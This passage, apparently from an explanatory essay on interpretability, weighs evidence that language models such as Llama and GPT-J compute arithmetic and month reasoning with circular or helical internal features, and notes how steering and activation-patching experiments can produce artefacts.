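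Feucht and colleagues suggest that the waves at layer 18 may not fully override what later layers compute. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, presents the steering as proof that the model uses the circles, but describes the story as "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote on the multiplier. The size of a change matters because, in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, moderate changes along the hard feature's direction affected only the answers about that feature, while extremely large ones also altered the answers about the easy feature.

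The evidence for decimal addition in Llama doesn't depend on the enlarged circles, because copying activations between prompts leaves the circles at their natural size. The directions found for addition and for months also worked when the researchers combined them across tasks, though the directions hadn't been trained for this. But copying can create artefacts too, because it combines part of one prompt's activation with the rest of another's, and the two may never occur together in normal use. This mismatch could also explain why Todd and colleagues' cleaner circles had so little effect in the original model. If so, their result understates how much the circles matter. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix patches in GPT-J carry the same risk, but they also removed the helix and found that the model got worse at addition.
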